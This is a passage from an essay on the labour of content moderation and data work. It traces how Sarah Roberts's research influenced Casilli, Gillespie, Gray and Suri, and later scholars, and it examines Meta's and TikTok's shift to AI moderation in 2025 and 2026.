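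Roberts studies only paid workers, but she too places users and moderators in the same cycle of production. Users supply the material, and moderators keep the site fit for them to return with more. *Recovering Tech's Humanity*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, quotes her 2019 book on the need for "an audience of users willing to upload and view content". Companies could spare their moderators by accepting fewer uploads, but Roberts, quoted in *Emotional labour offsetting*, observes that the content is "just too valuable a commodity".

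Casilli (2025), in *My New Book ‘Waiting for Robots’ Is Out Now*, goes further and puts badly paid moderators and unwitting users in "the same space of exploitation". That may be right about who profits, but it blurs a difference that Roberts's interviews show. A user who comes across footage of a killing can close the app, while Breen had to get through 1,500 or more videos that day.

### Where moderation ends and AI training begins

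When moderators remove a video they also label it, and engineers can use the label to train software. Casilli argues in the preface that this makes it hard to tell where moderation stops and the training of AI starts. Pieceworkers who judge the relevance of Google's search results both improve the ranking software and filter out hoaxes and violent sites. Staff at YouTube's outsourcing firms check whether videos break copyright or local law, and also improve the software that matches videos with advertisements. It is hard to see what these workers have in common because their titles differ. Google has "raters", Facebook has "reviewers", and other moderators are officially data analysts. Like Irani, Casilli thinks that companies obscure this work because investors are betting on automation.

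His examples are convincing, but a company can still hire different people for the two jobs. Someone has to deal with a flagged video soon, whereas a worker can label training examples next month, in another country, and perhaps only once. The overlap is also a reason to doubt that moderators are safe from automation, since each decision they make may help to build their replacement. Kelley (2026), in *Everything in Moderation*, discusses *Sky Daddy*, a 2025 novel in which a moderator is happy to be paid to "flatter a machine that would soon replace me".

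Casilli expected the replacement to keep failing, and in 2020 he had good evidence. In 2016, after journalists revealed that people were helping to choose the "personalized" news on Facebook, the company dismissed them and left the job to an algorithm. Promoters of fake news soon exploited the algorithm, and Facebook hired outside fact-checkers. When the Covid-19 lockdowns sent moderators home, Twitter admitted that its automated systems lacked context, and in several European countries Facebook gave moderators priority in returning to the office. Casilli ends the preface by predicting that human labor will "always" be necessary in a world of commercial platforms. But these episodes show the limits of software in 2016 and 2020, so they are weak evidence for a prediction about all future software.

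### What platforms did in 2025 and 2026

Roberts had been making a similar case since her 2014 dissertation. She discussed what the producers called the "oversold fantasy" of artificial intelligence on Earwolf's podcast *A.I. Doesn't Run the Internet; Exploited Humans Do* (2019). Her essay "Your AI Is a Human" appeared in March 2021 in *Your Computer Is on Fire*, edited by Mullaney, Peters and colleagues (2021). Gray and Suri's last-mile paradox is consistent with her argument, which was largely right about the technology of the time.

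As a prediction, it combines three claims, some of which could be true without the others: that AI cannot do the task alone, that companies will keep employing people to do it, and that work that disappears in one place will reappear in another.

AI can now do much of the work of content moderation, and some of it better than people. In March, Meta reported in *Boosting Your Support and Safety on Meta’s Apps With AI* (2026) that its new systems caught twice as much adult sexual solicitation as its review teams, with over 60 percent fewer mistakes. They also stopped 5,000 scam attempts a day that no team had caught. They work in languages spoken by 98 percent of people online, whereas Meta previously covered about 80 languages. Bloomberg's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) adds that the company built the systems on large language models, the technology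 behind chatbots.

People mostly agree that platforms should remove scams and solicitation, but there was less agreement about "Napalm Girl." Facebook's reviewers applied the rule accurately, so more accurate software would only have deleted the photograph faster. Whether the rule should make an exception for a famous picture of a war crime, or for a parody, is a question about values, of the kind Gillespie studies. AI may come to give good advice on it, but the company would still be responsible for the decision.

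Companies still employ people to moderate, though fewer than before. The journalist Dan Israel (2026) reports in *TikTok y Meta desmantelan sus equipos de moderación en Europa* that in summer 2025 TikTok dismissed teams of 300 people in the Netherlands, 150 in Germany and 300 in London. On July 1, 2026, TikTok announced 667 job cuts in Ireland, 40 percent of its staff there, mostly in the department that handles safety for Europe, the Middle East and Latin America. The Irish union's list of threatened jobs includes language experts, specialists in child abuse and the people who write the rules, so the cuts now reach the sort of policy staff that Gillespie interviewed.

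Elton (2026) reports in *TikTok is cutting human moderators in favour of AI* that TikTok removed more than 188 million videos in the second quarter of 2026 and attributes over 97 percent of the removals to automation. That leaves up to about 5.6 million videos that software did not remove alone. Lynda Ouazar, who moderated for TikTok for three years, told Elton that people protect the public from what the software misses. The 97 percent figure does not show whether she is right, because it covers only removed videos, not harmful ones that stayed up or any that a moderator checked and decided to keep.

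Meta is also automating content review, and AI was doing half of it by June 2026, according to Hutchinson (2026) in *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI*. That headline probably overstates the plan. The News International's *Why Meta plans to replace 90% of content moderation with AI* (2026), relaying a Financial Times report, describes a goal of giving AI more than 90 percent of the review workload for certain formats by the end of the year. A company can automate 90 percent of a workload without dismissing 90 percent of its reviewers, particularly if the remaining cases take the longest. Still, Meta has said it will rely less on outside vendors, and its cut of 8,000 jobs in May included people from its integrity teams, according to APC's *Meta’s AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

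Meta says it will keep people for the riskiest decisions, such as reports to the police and appeals over disabled accounts. It wants AI to take over "repetitive reviews of graphic content", which is close to what Breen did. If that happens, fewer people will have to watch such material, which would be a gain by Roberts's standards. The remaining moderators may see fewer bad videos but a larger share of difficult ones.

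AI does not explain all of the cuts, because a company that forbids less needs fewer moderators even if its software does not improve. Kelley describes a political retreat from moderation in the same period. In 2018 Facebook announced that it would expand its safety and security staff to about thirty thousand, but in January 2025 Mark Zuckerberg said it was time to get "back to our roots" and give people a voice. YouTube told its moderators to leave up some material they had previously removed.

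TikTok and Meta have shifted some moderation work to cheaper countries, as Dan Israel reports, which continues the pattern Roberts found when Manila's moderators blamed India for their shrinking team. Meta is also relying more on in-house experts, according to The Star's *Meta to reduce role of outside content moderators in favour of AI* (2026). Meta and YouTube have experimented with "community notes", which ask users instead of professionals to flag misinformation. These notes are the clearest support for Casilli's decision to study paid and unpaid activity together, since users now do for free part of what a company used to pay for.

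Companies have also created new data work, which involves producing, labeling, checking or filtering the data behind AI systems. Meta says that experts will train, oversee and evaluate its moderation software. It also assigned engineers to label data before the layoffs, according to *Why is Meta destroying its engineering organization?* (Orosz, 2026). Meta introduced software to record its employees' keystrokes and mouse movements so that AI agents could learn to do their jobs, according to a Reuters investigation cited in *Цукерберг хотів скоротити 60% працівників Meta і замінити їх ШІ* (InternetUA, 2026). Employees objected strongly. Meta then called off a second round of layoffs, partly because the agents had underdelivered, according to *Zuckerberg's plan to replace staff with AI lasted four months* (Stan, 2026). That plan concerned Meta's staff in general, so it is only indirect evidence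 about moderators.

Miller (2026), who spent a year in a robotics laboratory, gives another example in *Behind the Curtain*. Miller saw a humanoid robot hug a speaker on stage while an operator hidden from the audience controlled its movements. Part of this research appeared in 2024, so the robots it describes are probably less capable than today's.

These cases show that automation still creates jobs for people, but not that it creates as many as it removes, or that the moderators who lost their jobs in Dublin and London can get the new ones. Casilli's "always" may hold in the limited sense that platforms will keep some people to set rules, hear appeals and check the software, but that gives little assurance to people who moderate for a living.

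## Evidence of Roberts's influence: citations, joint work and later studies

Roberts finished her dissertation in 2014 and published her book in 2019. Gillespie's *Custodians of the Internet* came out in 2018, and Gray and Suri's *Ghost Work* and the French edition of Casilli's book came out in 2019. Anything these authors took from Roberts while writing must therefore have come from her dissertation, her articles or conversation. Footnotes and acknowledgments are the best places to look for it.

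### Who cites whom

The documented influence between Roberts and Irani runs from Irani to Roberts. Roberts cites a 2013 paper by Irani and Silberman, the founders of Turkopticon, in her dissertation's discussion of digital piecework. She had not interviewed anyone who moderated through Mechanical Turk, while Irani and Silberman had been working with its users for years.

In her 2025 history of Turkopticon, Irani does not cite Roberts, Gray and Suri, Gillespie or Casilli. She relies on the organizers' own statements because workers often complained to her about social scientists and other outsiders who described their lives for them. Most of the scholars she cites write about labor law, feminist theory or political organizing. The omission of Roberts is therefore weak evidence about what Irani has read or what she thinks of Roberts's work.

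Gillespie credits Roberts, though he uses her work for a fairly narrow purpose. In a note to his chapter on the labor of moderation, he writes that he relies on the journalists Adrian Chen and Catherine Buni and the scholars Roberts and Sarah Myers West for insight into this workforce. He takes one main argument from Roberts, that hiding the work also hides the choices behind what stays on a site. He also quotes her 2016 chapter, where she argues that companies assess a post "for its potential value as commodity".

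He does not adopt Roberts's classification of workplaces. He calls most outside moderators "crowdworkers", including the Philippine staff of the outsourcing firm TaskUs. Unlike pieceworkers on Mechanical Turk, TaskUs staff have managers and coworkers, a difference that Roberts's categories capture and his single term does not.

In the same pages, Gillespie cites Irani on how a platform can find workers at any hour and add more when the queue grows. He also cites an objection by Gray, his colleague at Microsoft Research, to the usual stories about traumatized moderators. She argues that writers who concentrate on shocking images may miss more ordinary worries, such as whether there will be enough work this month or whether one bad review will cut off the best-paid tasks. Gillespie is discussing press coverage. The objection would be unfair to Roberts, who wrote at length about short contracts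 and missing health insurance.

Gillespie thanks Gray for commenting on drafts of the book but does not mention Roberts in the acknowledgments. In the index, Roberts appears on one page and Chen on four. An index is a crude measure, but this one roughly reflects Roberts's role as one of several important sources for a single chapter. Some of what she and Gillespie have in common may also come from other people. Greg Downey, who studies information labor, sat on Roberts's doctoral committee, and Gillespie cites him in the same passage.

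In the introduction to *Ghost Work*, Gray and Suri also quote Gillespie on the choices platforms make about content they did not create. But they introduce content moderation through Joan and Kala, without naming any researcher who had studied moderators. They write that when they started asking questions in 2013, only economists, computer scientists and businesspeople were in the conversation. That is too sweeping, since Turkopticon had been running for several years by then and Roberts had finished her first set of interviews that January.

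They also call *Ghost Work* the first book to show both how such labor helps build AI and how the workers live. Casilli's *En attendant les robots* covered much of the same ground in the same year, so whether *Ghost Work* was first depends on how one defines the subject. Which book came first matters less here than whether Gray and Suri's work was independent of Roberts's. They found Joan and Kala through their own fieldwork, and Roberts's influence isn't needed to explain why they found moderators. If the two projects reached this hidden workforce separately, their agreement is better evidence for it than if one had followed the other.

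### Casilli's preface and Roberts's foreword

Casilli makes the largest claim for Roberts. In the preface to the 2020 French translation of her book, Casilli writes that she was the first to use the concept of commercial content moderation and that she gave impetus to a new field of research on both sides of the Atlantic. He lists people whose recent work, he says, takes inspiration from hers in many respects:

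- Lisa Nakamura, a scholar of digital media
- Tarleton Gillespie
- Camille Alloing and Julien Pierre, who wrote on the economics of online emotion
- Lauren Huret, an artist
- Nikos Smyrnaios and Emmanuel Marty, who studied comment moderation on French news sites

People write prefaces to praise the book in hand, so a list like this needs checking. The evidence supports Roberts's influence on Gillespie, though only in that one chapter. Her influence on Nakamura is more doubtful. Casilli cites Nakamura's 2015 study of the unpaid work of women of color who call out abuse on social media. Nakamura sat on Roberts's doctoral committee, so the influence is at least as likely to have run from Nakamura to Roberts.

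Casilli also broadens the concept, which Roberts had limited to paid moderators. He includes call-center staff, pieceworkers and people who calm quarrels on internet forums, a role volunteers have often filled. This looser definition suits his theory, which treats paid and unpaid activity as parts of one system.

Casilli's use of Roberts's research in a debate about law is better evidence of her influence than his compliments. In 2020 many people in France were discussing moderation as censorship that governments delegate to private companies. Casilli describes a French law against online hate, which the Constitutional Council quickly struck down, and a proposed European regulation on terrorist content. By his account, both would have required platforms to remove flagged material within an hour, without a judge's approval and with supposedly automated tools. He shares the concern of civil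 liberties groups that such deadlines would entrench the largest companies, the only ones with enough moderators to work around the clock. This argument works only if people do much of the moderating, as Roberts had documented.

Roberts in turn wrote the foreword to the 2025 English edition of Casilli's book. In *Waiting for Robots*, his announcement of that edition, Casilli quotes her as saying that the book "arrives just in time", when people are fixing their dreams and anxieties on ChatGPT, alongside endorsements from three other professors. In the quoted line, she recommends his work but does not identify an idea she took from it.

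### Joint publications and "The Cleaners"

In 2020 Roberts, Gillespie and seven other scholars, including West, published an article in *Internet Policy Review* on where research into content moderation should go next. They argued that public debate paid too much attention to high-profile incidents and the largest American platforms, when moderation takes many other forms. By then Roberts and Gillespie belonged to a recognizable field with a shared agenda, but an article with nine authors is poor evidence of which of them influenced the others.

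Gillespie and Gray later joined two colleagues to write about red-teaming, in which people test an AI model by trying to make it produce harmful output. They apply lessons from content moderation, asking what values guide the testing, how companies arrange the labor and how the work affects testers' mental health. Gillespie had asked about values in his book on platforms, and Gray had asked about labor arrangements in hers. The mental health question is similar to what Roberts had asked Breen, Santos and Brooks.

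The resemblance is real, but Roberts did not co-write the paper, and by then many other people had reported on moderators' distress. The paper is therefore better evidence for the influence of moderation research generally than for hers alone. Red-teaming also differs from moderation in that workers may have to invent abusive requests rather than judge what somebody else has posted, which could be a different kind of strain.

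Roberts reached a wider audience through *The Cleaners* (2018), a documentary by Hans Block and Moritz Riesewieck about moderators in Manila. Casilli notes that she was its scientific adviser, although the credit alone does not show which parts of the film she influenced.

Shared imagery is less reliable evidence. The film's German title, *Im Schatten der Netzwelt*, places its subjects in the shadow of the online world, and the subtitle of Roberts's book a year later puts moderation "in the shadows of social media". The directors may have taken the image from Roberts, or she from them, or both may have chosen an obvious metaphor independently. Cleaning metaphors are even more common, so they are weak evidence that one writer copied another. Irani wrote about "data janitors" in 2015, Smyrnaios and Marty used a French phrase for "net cleaner" in the title of their 2017 study, and Gillespie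 wrote about custodians.

### Later studies of data workers

In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Julián Posada on the People Powering AI and the Platforms Exploiting Them*, Posada, who teaches at Yale, credits his mentor Casilli, along with Gray and Irani, with leading him to his subject. He calls the three pioneers of research on data work but does not include Roberts among them. Posada recalls that around 2018 statements of AI ethics rarely mentioned labor, except as something AI would affect in the future. He learned from these three that AI already depended on workers. He also shared a grant with Casilli and others to turn a European research network on digital labor into an international one. The mentorship and the shared grant are much stronger evidence of Casilli's influence than a citation would be.

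Posada's book *Platform Extractivism*, published in October 2026, combines interviews with 38 data workers, most of them Venezuelan, with analyses of web traffic and of the instructions for labeling tasks. An excerpt, *Data Work and Platform Extractivism* (Posada, 2026), describes one family. The parents had moved from Venezuela to Colombia, lost their incomes in the pandemic and gone home. Their 13-year-old son began labeling pictures of cars and road signs for a platform called Hive, using an old computer the government had given to schoolchildren, and made 18 cents. Soon the whole family was doing it. On their best day, in December 2020, they earned $20. By the following summer they could not make $5 a week, the minimum Hive required before it would pay them.

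Posada's subject is much closer to Gray and Suri's than to Roberts's. The family he studied labeled streets, apartments and supermarket products, so research on disturbing images would have helped him very little. But his evidence also qualifies Gray and Suri's, because they suggested that many Indian workers had some financial security before they began, while this family turned to data work after losing almost everything else. Posada interprets the family's situation through Latin American writing on extractivism, in which outsiders profit from a region's resources and labor.

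In the Data Workers' Inquiry, content moderators and data labelers research their own working conditions with support from the Distributed AI Research Institute. Irani's references show that one of its coordinators is Krystal Kauffman, who followed Sherry Stanley as lead organizer of Irani's project Turkopticon. Contributors have written about Syrian refugees in Lebanon who label data, Mechanical Turk workers who are paid in gift cards, and what happened to workers in Kenya when the labeling platform Remotasks closed there. Richard Mathenge contributed a video on the African Content Moderators Union.

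The Inquiry is modeled on a questionnaire that Karl Marx wrote for French workers in 1880. Its participants include both the kind of moderators Roberts interviewed and the pieceworkers she had been unable to reach. Roberts chose the questions and gave her interviewees pseudonyms, whereas Inquiry participants Mathenge and Kauffman gave their accounts under their own names.

The Communications Workers of America, a US union, was involved in a 2025 report called *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*. The title echoes Gray and Suri's term, but by then many people used the term without having read *Ghost Work*. The title is therefore weak evidence that the report's researchers relied on the book, though it suggests they expected readers to recognize its vocabulary. Roberts's full term, "commercial content moderation", has not caught on in the same way, and journalists usually drop "commercial". The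 work is now far better known than it was in 2010, but the shorter term blurs her distinction between paid and volunteer moderators.

### Lawsuits, unions and the press

Since Roberts described their work in her dissertation, moderators have sued technology companies over the kind of harm she wrote about. Two sued Microsoft over post-traumatic stress after reviewing violent material, and in 2020 Facebook agreed to pay $52 million to settle with moderators who had developed the condition on the job.

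The lawsuits came after her research, but that does not show that it led to them, since the moderators had their own injuries to complain about and could recognize them without her work. Better evidence would be a legal complaint that cites her, testimony she gave in a case, or a plaintiff who decided to sue after reading her.

Casilli credits moderators, not Roberts, for these cases, even though he was writing a preface to her book. In his view, the class action by AOL's volunteers opened the way for the later suits and so for official recognition of the psychological risks. This link is also uncertain, because AOL's volunteers wanted pay for their work, while the moderators who sued Microsoft and Facebook wanted compensation for harm.

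Bad publicity has also changed company policy. In May 2017 Mark Zuckerberg promised to add 3,000 moderators to the 4,500 Facebook already relied on. Gillespie attributes this to criticism of Facebook after people broadcast murders and suicides on Facebook Live. Roberts wanted better conditions for the people who watch such videos. Hiring more moderators can get the videos removed faster, but it does not necessarily improve those conditions.

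The African Content Moderators Union's documented connections are with the Data Workers' Inquiry and, through it, with Turkopticon. These connections show cooperation among organized workers but do not establish that Roberts inspired the union. The members' own grievances are a more obvious explanation for why it formed.

Journalists influenced Roberts before her own work had any influence. Brad Stone's 2010 New York Times story started her research, and her dissertation drew on Chen's 2012 reporting for Gawker. Chen's Wired article on moderators in the Philippines appeared in October 2014, when Roberts was still writing that she wanted to go there. Chen had help that Roberts lacked, because the chief executive of Whisper, an anonymous messaging app, invited him to see how the company handled moderation. Gillespie thinks Whisper probably wanted to calm concerns about harassment on its service,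 but Chen still obtained details that companies normally kept secret, including pay of between $1 and $4 an hour.

Some of the most useful testimony came from workers themselves. Gillespie quotes a TechRepublic interview in which Kristy Milland, an activist among Mechanical Turk workers, described tagging ISIS screenshots for about 10 cents a photo, including one of a basket full of severed heads. Her account complicates the contrast between Breen's war footage and Joan's nude photographs, because people paid by the task also see the worst material. They may see it alone at home, without even the group session with psychologists that MegaTech gave Brooks.
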